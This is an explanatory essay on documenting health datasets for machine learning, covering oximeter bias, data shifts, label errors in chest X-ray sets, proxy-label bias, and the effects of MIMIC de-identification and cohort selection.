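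*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared 87,971 pairs of readings from five databases, including MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Hidden hypoxaemia, defined as a true level below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more, occurred in about 7% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 5% of White and Asian patients. The risk was 5% for White patients with a reading of 94% and for Black patients with a reading of 97%. Race is a crude substitute for skin tone, so these figures may understate or overstate the effect of skin tone.

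Doctors had also ordered the arterial blood test more often for White patients (5.6% of hospital visits) than for Black patients (2.8%) or Hispanic patients (1.9%), despite similar scores for heart and lung failure. In these databases, the test results that could reveal the oximeter's error are therefore missing more often for the groups with more hidden hypoxaemia.

Suppose a developer treats oximeter readings as the truth in a dataset of 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin, where 100 patients in each group have low oxygen. The oximeter misses 10 of these cases in patients with light skin and 30 in patients with dark skin, so the dataset records 90 and 70 cases, and patients with dark skin appear healthier. A model that reproduced the readings perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its real sensitivity would be 90% for light skin and 70%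 for dark skin. Comparing the groups would not reveal the problem, because the developer would be checking the model against the same inaccurate readings.

The error can also pass into columns that don't mention oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) covers a study of people whose breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Of the breathing events seen in airflow measurements, oximeter-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in White participants. If a dataset includes only the final severity score, consumers can't tell from it that an oximeter was involved.

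Removing patients' race from the file wouldn't solve the problem. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) found that models can partly infer race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, with an AUC of 0.64 even when the signs came only from invasive measurements. Removing the race column would also make it harder for the consumer to check for differences.

It is less clear how much the error harms patients. In the study by Wong and colleagues, patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital more often, but they may have been sicker in ways the records don't capture. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found the evidence on differences in clinical impact insufficient for firm conclusions.

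Alderman and colleagues recommend that curators state, where possible, how they acquired each variable, including the devices, sensors and software. The exact oximeter model matters because the five home oximeters differed so much. Its name may not help consumers immediately, since Sleep Review reports that only 25% of US clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 contain any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. But if someone tests that oximeter model years later, consumers will need the curator's record of which readings came from it to apply the findings to old data.

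Marle Valley's curator might write:

> Oxygen saturation readings come from fingertip pulse oximeters. Our wards changed oximeter models in June 2020, and the "device" column gives the model for each reading. Oximeters can read too high on darker skin, especially when oxygen is low. We did not measure skin tone, and ethnicity is a poor substitute for it. For 4% of readings, mostly from intensive care, we also supply an arterial blood result from within five minutes of the reading. We have not corrected any readings.

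### Changes over time

A data shift is a difference in the distribution of data between periods, places or groups. Shifts over time can come from changes in patients' health or in how hospitals treat patients and record their data.

A new coding system can make a disease seem to appear or vanish. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 14,000 to almost 70,000. A consumer who searches for only the old codes will find no cases after the switch. New record software can move a measurement to another column or change its units. A more sensitive blood test can find mild cases that the previous one missed.

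Payment can have a similar effect. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. *Variation in methods, results and reporting in electronic health record-based studies*, a 2019 review of research on gout, recommends that researchers account for changes in payment, guidelines and code classifications, and that data providers publish the results of their quality checks.

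New treatments change outcomes for patients with the same measurements. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 500 patients a 20% risk of dying within a year, so about 100 will die. If a new drug then halves that risk, about 50 of 500 similar patients will die, but the model will still predict 100. If the drug halves every patient's risk, their ranking by risk stays the same, so the AUC may hardly change. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could therefore miss that the model now overestimates risk.

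In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) documented a model performing worse after a hospital changed its record software. They used MIMIC-III, with special permission to see the years of treatment, which the public version hides. In 2008 the Boston hospital had replaced the record system in its intensive-care units, and the new system stored many of the same measurements under different codes. The team trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. For one type of model, the AUC for predicting death fell by 0.29 after the switch. When they first grouped the codes into clinical concepts, such as heart rate, it fell by 0.06.

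The experiment used old records, so no patients were at risk. It suggests that much of the drop was avoidable, since a consumer who knew about the new codes could have matched them to the old ones. A developer given the public file without an explanation would probably have mixed patients from both systems in training and testing and never seen the drop.

Consumers can sometimes see a sudden jump in a graph, but they may not be able to tell a new disease from a new form. A gradual change is easier to miss. A simple log of known and expected changes, with a row for each, would cover most of what Alderman and colleagues recommend. Marle Valley's might look like this:

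| Date | What changed | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Clinics may have changed blood analysers; we have no records | Possible jumps in blood results; not checked |
| April 2019 | The health authority began paying for each completed foot check | Recorded ulcers rose by a third that year, probably because nurses checked more feet |
| September 2019 | The smaller hospital replaced its record software | Kidney results have a new code and new units; we converted the old ones |
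| March 2020 | Most clinic appointments moved to the telephone | Few weights or blood pressures until August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Wards bought a different model of pulse oximeter | Average readings rose by 0.5 points; we don't know which model is more accurate |
| May 2021 | The larger hospital began testing C-reactive protein in all emergency patients | A result is no longer a sign that a doctor suspected infection |
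| January 2022 | Clinics began prescribing a new diabetes drug | Expected falls in weight and blood sugar; not yet measured |

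## Labels: how the recorded answer was decided

The 2019 jump in Marle Valley's recorded foot ulcers matters most to a developer whose model predicts ulcers, because the change is in the label. Developers can leave an unreliable blood test out of a model, but they need the label both to train the model and to evaluate it.

One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed said that understanding how labels are generated is "often the most difficult aspect", and gave chest X-rays as an example.

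### Six ways to make a label

| Method | Example | What can go wrong | What the curator should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | A radiologist looks at an X-ray and marks pneumonia | Readers differ, or lack facts that the patient's own doctor had | Number and training of readers, what they could see, their instructions, how often they agreed, how they settled disagreements |
| Billing code | A hospital billed for a stroke | The code may reflect a suspicion, an old illness or what the insurer pays for | Exact codes and edition, how often a code had to appear, any check against patients' notes |
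| Rule on test results | Kidney injury, if a blood marker rises by half | Untested patients look healthy, and another cut-off selects other patients | Formula, units, time window, and the label for people with no test |
| Text mining | A program finds "pneumonia" in a report | The program misreads "no sign of pneumonia", or the radiologist left the finding out | Program, version, rules, handling of "possible", accuracy against the images as well as the reports |
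| Another model | A model trained on 4,000 labelled images labels 100,000 more | The first model's mistakes spread to the new labels | The model's training data, its accuracy on this dataset, which labels a person checked |
| Proxy | Cost of care stands for need for care | The two may differ more in some groups than in others | What the label really measures, why the curator chose it, how the error varies between groups |

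Curators can mix these methods. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 160,000 chest X-rays, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest. Consumers can tell the two kinds of label apart, so Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) were able to test them separately in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*.

The reliability of expert labels depends on the instructions the experts are given. For MURA, a set of 40,561 X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder, radiologists at Stanford marked each examination "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual reports. Nobody specified what counted as abnormal. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) relabelled 714 of the examinations. The Stanford radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of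 those with worn joints. According to the Stanford team, many of the radiologists had taken the question to mean "normal for age". Consumers could not test this explanation, because the dataset doesn't include patients' ages.

The MURA documentation made the gap harder to notice. Its curators reviewed 100 abnormal examinations and reported that 35 showed worn joints, which suggests that the label covers them. If they had also reviewed some normal ones, they would probably have found worn joints there too.

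Measures of agreement can also mislead. Suppose two radiologists each mark 20 of the same 1,000 X-rays as abnormal, but only 10 of their choices coincide. They agree on 980 images, or 98%, even though each rejects half of the other's abnormal cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement (0.98), and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both had marked 2% of the images at random (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.961). Kappa is therefore about 0.49, which researchers usually call "moderate". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

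For its foot ulcer label, Marle Valley's curator might write:

> "Foot ulcer" is 1 if a nurse recorded an ulcer at a yearly check or a hospital doctor entered one of the four diagnosis codes listed below. It is 0 for everyone else, including the 14% who missed their check. Nurses knew the patient's history and followed the region's 2016 guide, which counts only broken skin below the ankle. To test the label, two podiatrists separately examined photographs of 300 patients' feet without seeing the nurses' answers. They agreed on 281 (kappa 0.86) and settled the other 19 by discussion. Our label had missed 12 of the 96 ulcers they found, mostly small ones between the toes. We chose many of the 300 because a nurse had suspected an ulcer, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole file.

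### Text mining and rare findings

Suppose a program labels 100,000 X-rays from their reports, and 2% of the images are abnormal. The program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Really abnormal | Really normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program labels it abnormal | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Program labels it normal | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

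The program labels about 94.9% of the images correctly, but only 27% of its "abnormal" labels are correct. A curator could therefore truthfully advertise almost 95% accuracy even though most of the abnormal labels are wrong. Raising the 27% to 90% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of 99.8%. The share of abnormal labels that are correct, or PPV, also rises with prevalence. If 20% of the images were abnormal, it would be 82%, so a good result at a hospital with sicker patients may not hold where fewer images are abnormal.

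Suppose a developer uses these labels to test a perfect model, which flags only the 2,000 abnormal images. Because 4,900 of the 6,700 images labeled abnormal are actually normal, the model's measured sensitivity is 27%. A model that reproduced the program's mistakes would score 100%.

Noisy labels are less of a problem in training than in testing, because a model can often learn despite some errors if it has enough images. Oakden-Rayner therefore suggests that curators release a smaller test set that experts have labelled by looking at the images.

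### Checking the ChestX-ray14 labels

ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which had eight disease labels. The curators expanded these to 14 later that year.

Two programs searched the radiologists' reports for disease names, and the team merged the results to miss as few as possible. Handwritten rules about grammar then removed negated and uncertain mentions. For example, the rules applied "clear of" to all three items in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", while a simple program might apply it only to the first. An image whose report named no disease got the label "normal".

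The team had no hand-labelled reports of its own, so it tested the method on 2,435 hand-annotated public reports from Indiana. On average, 90% of the disease labels the method assigned were correct, and it found 91% of the diseases that the annotators had listed. Some of the figures for individual diseases are based on few cases, since only 22 of the reports had a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse) and only 15 had a mass.

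This test measured how accurately the method extracted labels from reports, not whether the images showed the disease. The dataset's documentation nevertheless described the labels as "expected to have accuracy >90%".

Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label and applied two standards. The generous one accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and the stricter one was closer to everyday practice. For some of the findings, the table shows the share of positive labels that were correct.

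| Label | Original test, against reports | Against images, generous | Against images, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | Not tested | 14% | 10% |

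The emphysema label failed because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), not the lung disease.

Most of the other errors probably occur because radiologists leave findings out of their reports. They write for colleagues who already know the patient, so they omit old or irrelevant findings and sometimes write only that nothing has changed since the previous exam. Even a program that read every report perfectly could not recover the missing findings.

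The check has weaknesses. It relied on one radiologist, and with only 50 images, a result of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 56% to 81%. The curators had also reduced the images to 255 shades of grey, which often made the heart look solid white and hid anything behind it. The radiologists who wrote the original reports may also have known that a patient had a fever, which would make "pneumonia" a reasonable label for an ambiguous shadow.

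Other experts have also disagreed with the labels. Cheplygina and colleagues compared them with three sets of labels that experts had produced in separate projects, and found moderate agreement at best and almost none for pneumonia. A fourth set agreed well with the original labels, but this is weak evidence in their favour, because Wang's team had told a radiologist which disease to look for in each image and asked for a box around it.

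In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels they reviewed in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The paper recommends that curators document the text-mining program, its version, its rules and how it treats uncertain findings. Consumers of ChestX-ray14 can't rerun the labelling with a better program, because its reports are not public. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a more open dataset, which has labels from two text-mining programs and a parent dataset that includes the reports.

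### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

Pneumothorax appears to be among the most reliable labels in the table. But Oakden-Rayner noticed that 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. In many of those images, the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

Labels text-mined from radiology reports can teach a model a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. For example, a doctor finds a pneumothorax, inserts a drain and orders another X-ray to check the lung. The radiologist mentions the pneumothorax in the new report, even if it has almost gone, and the text-mining program labels the image positive. A model learns whatever separates positive images from negative ones, and a drain is easier to see than the faint line at the edge of a collapsed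 lung. If 80 of 100 positive images show a drain, a model that detects only drains has a sensitivity of 80%, but it would miss every case in an emergency department where patients haven't been treated yet.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested an existing model trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and saw that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains treat pneumothorax, so the model did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

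The team calls this hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers unmarked subgroups on which a model performs differently. A shortcut is only one possible cause. In a set of hip X-rays, a model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Consumers can sometimes find such subgroups without a radiologist. When the team used software to sort the pneumothorax images into clusters, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. The method did not reveal the subgroups in MURA.

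Wrong labels may account for some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. Suppose 40% of the drain-free images labeled "pneumothorax" don't show a pneumothorax, and the model ranks them no higher than ordinary negative images. Its measured AUC for the drain-free group would then be about 0.76 (0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.5), even if it detected real cases equally well with or without a drain. The 40% is rough because a sample of 50 positive images would include only about ten without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the better labels for images with drains to contribute to the difference.

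Still, later evidence makes it hard to doubt that models use the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was visible, whether or not the label was positive. Wrong labels in the drain-free group would not explain that. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result with drain labels from a model trained on MIMIC-CXR. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a study in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had chest tubes, and sensitivity fell by 13.2% on images without them.

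Researchers have also tried to supply the missing labels. Two members of Cheplygina's team, neither with medical training, studied guides to reading X-rays, then marked drains in 3,543 of the positive images in ChestX-ray14. A drain detector trained on their labels did about as well when tested against a radiologist's labels as against their own, which suggests that people agree much more easily on drains than on diseases.

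Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in a newer model, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. This doesn't show that the shortcut has gone, because they also divided the negative images by drain, so within each group a drain could do little to help the model tell positive from negative. The drain labels for the negative images came from another model, and three of the five images the team inspected were marked "no drain" but showed one. These errors are a good reason to ask for the labels' error rate, though five images are too few to estimate it.

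People still use ChestX-ray14 to test new models. In November 2026, Kale and Bajwa, in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models that answer questions about images whether X-rays showed particular findings. Two of the models detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, while two others detected 38% and 67%. Because of the known problems with the labels and drains, Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on images in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. They could do this only because someone had documented what was wrong with the first set of labels. The first two models again detected none of 432, and the other two detected 47% and 86%.

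### Cost as a stand-in for need

A proxy label can mislead even when every recorded value is correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

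Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. It covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it for them. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with their health, which they measured from diagnoses, blood tests and vital signs.

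At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The researchers attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Average costs would not have revealed this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540) but also had more chronic conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

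The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. The new label removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

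The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the study found. Blood tests suggest the gap was real, since Black patients also had higher average blood sugar.

Documentation alone probably would not have prevented the error. The manufacturer already knew that its program predicted cost, so it would have learned nothing new from a label description such as "total cost in the following year". It would also have needed to know how the relationship between cost and illness differed between Black and White patients, which nobody can work out from bills alone. Cost also looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy. The researchers, quoted by Chicago Booth, wrote that this kind of bias "can arise from reasonable choices".

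A fuller account of the label could have prompted someone to check. A curator of insurance claims could have written that cost measures the care people received, and that people with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill. Alderman and colleagues call the cost label the root cause of the bias, and their item on labels covers proxies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* similarly asks developers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

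Such a note would have been most useful to hospitals that bought the program, because they had the medical records needed to test it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of treatment rather than good health, and that compliance staff may not have known how to audit the scores. The note would probably have made the error easier to find, but someone would still have had to compare the scores with patients' health.

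### Diagnoses with no single right answer

Each mistake described so far had a correct answer that someone could in principle have found. In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that medicine often has no such answer. Diagnostic categories can be fuzzy or provisional, specialists often disagree, and two doctors may legitimately give the same patient different codes. They call for several expert readers and for methods that model their disagreement instead of hiding it.

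Curators can publish each reader's answer instead of a single label. Suppose three radiologists read 1,000 X-rays, and a majority sees pneumonia in 100 of them. The three are unanimous on 60 of those cases and split two to one on the other 40. A model that misses 20 of the 100 has a sensitivity of 80%. If all 20 are split cases, the model found every unanimous case, but if all 20 are unanimous cases, it missed a third of the clearest ones. A consumer who has only the majority label can't tell which is true.

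Individual readings also let consumers choose a strict or lenient definition to suit the task, or train a model on the share of readers who saw the disease. Curators who keep only the confident answers make a dataset look easier than clinical work. Cheplygina and colleagues, for example, had their annotators record how sure they were about each drain, but the combined labels cover only the images on which both annotators were certain.

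There are reasonable objections to collecting and publishing several readings of each case. Extra readings cost money, and radiologists may not want a public record of their mistakes, although using code numbers instead of names would help. Readers may also disagree because one was careless rather than because the case is ambiguous. Adding readers doesn't help if they all lack the same information. Pneumonia often can't be confirmed or ruled out from an X-ray alone, so three radiologists who don't know about the patient's fever could agree and all be wrong. A later test or an autopsy would be better evidence than another reading.

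Few teams could obtain three readings of every image in a dataset the size of MIMIC-CXR, but doing so is feasible for a test set of a few hundred. MURA's curators had three radiologists label 207 examinations for testing, then combined their answers by majority vote.

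## Processing, de-identification, versions and copies

Health data keep changing after labelling. Curators remove patients' identities, reorganise tables, compress images and correct mistakes. Consumers then select the patients they want, and some publish their own copies. Any of these steps can make it impossible to answer a question that the original records could have settled.

The MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) databases are a good example because their curators document many of the steps. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2022. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe how they extracted the records, merged and simplified the tables, and then de-identified them. They removed the audit trails but chose not to clean the data,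 so implausible values remain.

### What shifted dates rule out

As in MIMIC-CXR, the curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves intervals within one patient's record but not between patients. Two patients with the same published admission date may have been treated ten years apart. If one patient was admitted on day *a* and another on day *b*, and their dates were shifted by *s*₁ and *s*₂ days, the published interval is *b* − *a* + (*s*₂ − *s*₁), and users can't recover the true interval without knowing the shifts.

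Curators can choose date shifts that preserve some calendar information. A shift that is a multiple of seven days, for example, keeps the weekday. According to the MIMIC website, the dates in MIMIC-III have the right weekday and season but a random year. For MIMIC-IV, the curators preserved an approximate year instead of the weekday and season (MIMIC).

| Can a consumer find out... | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
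|---|---|---|
| whether blood pressure rose within an hour of a drug? | Yes | Yes |
| whether patients admitted at night die more often? | Yes | Yes |
| whether patients admitted at weekends die more often? | Yes | No |
| whether pneumonia is more common in winter? | Yes | No |
| whether survival improved over a decade? | No | Roughly |
| whether survival changed after a guideline came out one March? | No | No |
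| whether the unit was full when a patient arrived? | No | No |

Consumers sometimes adapt their plans to the information that remains in a dataset. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) could not use MIMIC-III to test a model on later patients, so it trained the model on weekday admissions and tested it on weekend ones.

Others have been confused about the weekdays in MIMIC-III. Faust, Feldman and Chawla (2019), in *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics*, compared the dataset's weekday and weekend patients. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database*, objected that the results might be unreliable because the dates were shifted. Faust's team replied that the weekdays were accurate, but that the official documentation didn't say so. They had found this information on a web page for a 2018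 data competition. The official documentation now includes it.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in *The weekend effect on 28-day mortality in septic patients*, using MIMIC-IV, where date shifting has removed the true weekdays. They studied 20,261 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found no weekend effect, with 17.4% of weekend patients and 17.9% of weekday patients dying within 28 days. They don't mention the date shift in their methods section.

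The "weekends" in the 2025 study look like random days. The weekend group has 5,792 of the 20,261 patients, almost exactly two-sevenths (5,789). Planned admissions, which hospitals usually schedule for weekdays, made up 4.8% of the weekend group and 5.1% of the weekday group. The median arrival time was 1 pm in both groups. In the MIMIC-III study, which used the real days of the week, 27% of weekend patients arrived between midnight and 8 am, compared with 19% of weekday patients. The two studies selected different patients, so this comparison is rough. Still, we probably can't learn anything about weekends from the 2025 result.

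The years in MIMIC-IV also need care, because a stay's real year can be narrowed only to a three-year range. Each patient has an "anchor year", which is one of the shifted years, and a three-year period that contains the corresponding real year. If the anchor year is 2158 and the period is 2011–2013, a stay in 2158 took place in one of those three years, and a stay in 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015.

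*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses the periods sensibly. The team developed a model on patients from the 2008–2016 periods and tested it on 6,142 stays from the 2017–2019 period and 4,753 from 2020–2022. They report results by period instead of by calendar year, because a stay can fall just outside its patient's period.

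By contrast, *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes the anchor year as "the real admission year" and uses it to order patients. If the team's code matches that description, their "strict temporal split" is close to a random split. The column's name may have contributed to the mistake. According to the MIMIC change log, the curators renamed the old "anchor_year" column "anchor_year_group" in June 2020 and gave the name "anchor_year" to the shifted year. Code written for the first release could therefore still find an "anchor_year" column, but it would contain shifted years.

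The weekend studies show why consumers need to know about date shifts, but some data managers doubt that shifts need documenting. On the forum of OHDSI, a network for research on health records, Chris Roeder asked how to record one. Christian Reich replied that the "analytics work just the same" and that the shift happens before the database exists. Reich's point holds for intervals within one patient's record. Roeder answered that someone might want to know the standard of care in the year of treatment. If the documentation doesn't mention a shift, consumers can at least check whether routine appointments are as common on Sundays as on Tuesdays, a sign that dates were shifted.

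### Other changes before release

De-identification also affects ages. In MIMIC-III, anyone over 89 has a false birth date that makes them appear 300 years old at their first admission. In MIMIC-IV, everyone over 89 is recorded as 91. Suppose 950 patients have an average age of 60 and another 50 have an average age of 94. The overall average is 61.7, but a consumer who treated the recorded ages as real would calculate 72.0 with the MIMIC-III method and about 61.6 with the MIMIC-IV method. The newer method distorts the average far less, but a consumer is less likely to notice that 91 is a code. Consumers can't use either version to study how risk changes with age after 89.

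De-identification can remove medical information along with identifying text. In MIMIC-IV, three underscores replace identifying details in comments on laboratory tests, and some comments contain only underscores. In early versions, de-identification also deleted some laboratory values, many of which the curators later restored. A consumer could have wrongly attributed the resulting blanks to doctors' decisions.

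The MIMIC-III curators originally shifted dates in the text of clinical notes by a different amount from dates in the tables, according to the MIMIC change log. Until they corrected this, a consumer could not use a date mentioned in a note to find the matching blood test.

Curators also merge categories in columns other than ethnicity. Up to version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, the insurance column had only Medicare, Medicaid and "Other", and 46.8% of patients in Qu's sepsis cohort were "Other". Version 3.0 added private insurance, self-payment and free care as separate categories. It also gave the main language of patients who didn't speak English, which earlier versions recorded only as a question mark.

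Curators often convert a hospital's own codes into standard ones so that consumers can combine datasets, but mistakes in the conversion are hard to see afterwards. MIMIC-IV once had a column of codes from LOINC, a standard vocabulary for laboratory tests. After a user reported errors, the curators removed the column and moved the conversion work to a public repository where anyone could help. Publishing the original code beside the converted one is safer because consumers can then redo the conversion.

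Images lose detail through compression. A typical digital X-ray with 12 bits per pixel has 4,096 shades of grey, while an ordinary JPEG has 256, so about 16 shades become one. The loss may not matter for finding a broken arm, but it caused problems in ChestX-ray14. A curator should state the original and final resolution, the number of shades, and how the software determined which part of the brightness range to keep.

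Curators may release synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones. These are useful for testing software, but they lack any pattern the program failed to learn and may contain patterns that no real patient has. In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a documentation scheme on 498,000 synthetic clinical notes. They warn that developers should validate models on real data before using them in care.

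### Same database, different patients

Before training a model, consumers extract a cohort, the set of patients or hospital stays they will study. MIMIC-IV has 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. If one team uses every stay and another uses only each person's first, their cohorts differ by 29,092 stays. A patient who leaves intensive care for a planned operation and comes back also has two stays. Johnson and colleagues could not reliably distinguish these cases from unexpected readmissions, so they left consumers to decide how to treat them. A developer who overlooks this might build a model that predicts readmissions that were already planned.

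Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested whether published descriptions are enough to rebuild a cohort. They found 28 studies, covering 38 experiments, that used MIMIC to predict deaths. For each experiment, they applied the published selection rules to MIMIC-III and compared the resulting number of patients or stays with the number reported.

In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. In the worst case, the study had reported a cohort of 10,202 and the team's rebuilt cohort had 21,969. The problem may be larger than these results show, since the team had excluded two studies whose criteria were too complex to reproduce.

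Many papers left out basic rules for selecting patients, such as the minimum length of stay or whether readmissions counted. Some rules were ambiguous. "Medical intensive-care patients" could mean patients in the medical unit's beds or patients under the care of its doctors, and the two groups differ. Some studies of deaths within a year of discharge had probably excluded patients who died in hospital, but the papers didn't mention it, perhaps because it seemed obvious.

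Two of the studies had similar criteria, adults who stayed at least 17 or 24 hours, but reported cohorts of 9,683 and 13,923. When the team rebuilt the cohorts, the first was larger, at 18,396 compared with 17,545.

A rebuilt cohort can be the right size and still contain the wrong patients. The team counted a 2009 study among their closest matches because they got 10,696 stays where it had 10,066, and they credit the detailed description in a PhD thesis for the match. But the study reported that 17.0% of patients died, compared with 6.35% in the rebuilt cohort, so either the patients or the definition of death must have differed.

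These differences make it hard to know whether a new model is any good. The team also trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort, using simple measurements. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. The team acknowledges that the comparison is unreliable when the cohorts don't match, and that many of the original studies weren't mainly trying to predict deaths. They didn't contact the original researchers because they wanted to test the papers alone.

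Their main recommendation was to publish the code that selects the patients, which only 3 of the 28 studies had done. This seems right, because code must specify every detail that a sentence can leave ambiguous. The code still needs a short written explanation, or readers won't know whether an odd rule was deliberate.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. Murugan (2024), in *Implementing Fairness in Real-World Healthcare Machine Learning through Datasheet for Database*, surveyed six years of models trained on MIMIC. On the popular task of predicting deaths in intensive care with MIMIC-IV, a naive baseline outperformed the leading model. Murugan then wrote a Datasheet for version 2.0 to help developers understand the data.

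Researchers still disagree about who has a disease. In *Concerns regarding sepsis identification using ICD codes in MIMIC-IV based research*, Wang and Zhang (2025) objected to a study that used billing codes to find patients with sepsis. They prefer the Sepsis-3 criteria, which use a score for organ failure. Both definitions can be defended, but they select different people, so a paper that says only "patients with sepsis" is incomplete.

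Other researchers can at least download MIMIC and try to check work based on it. Alberto and colleagues describe an inflammatory bowel disease model developed on US veterans' records that outsiders can't access. The team that validated it used a commercial dataset, so anyone who wants to check the validation has to buy a licence.

### Patients in both training and test sets

If a developer divides hospital stays at random and uses 80% of them for training, the probability that a patient with *k* stays appears in both the training and test sets is 1 − 0.8^*k* − 0.2^*k*. That is 32% for two stays, 48% for three and 67% for five. The sickest patients tend to have the most stays, so they are the most likely to appear in both sets.

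Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, and 300 of them show patients who are also in the training set. If the model is right about 95% of those and 75% of the others, its measured accuracy is 81%. At a new hospital, where none of the patients are in the training set, its accuracy would be 75%.

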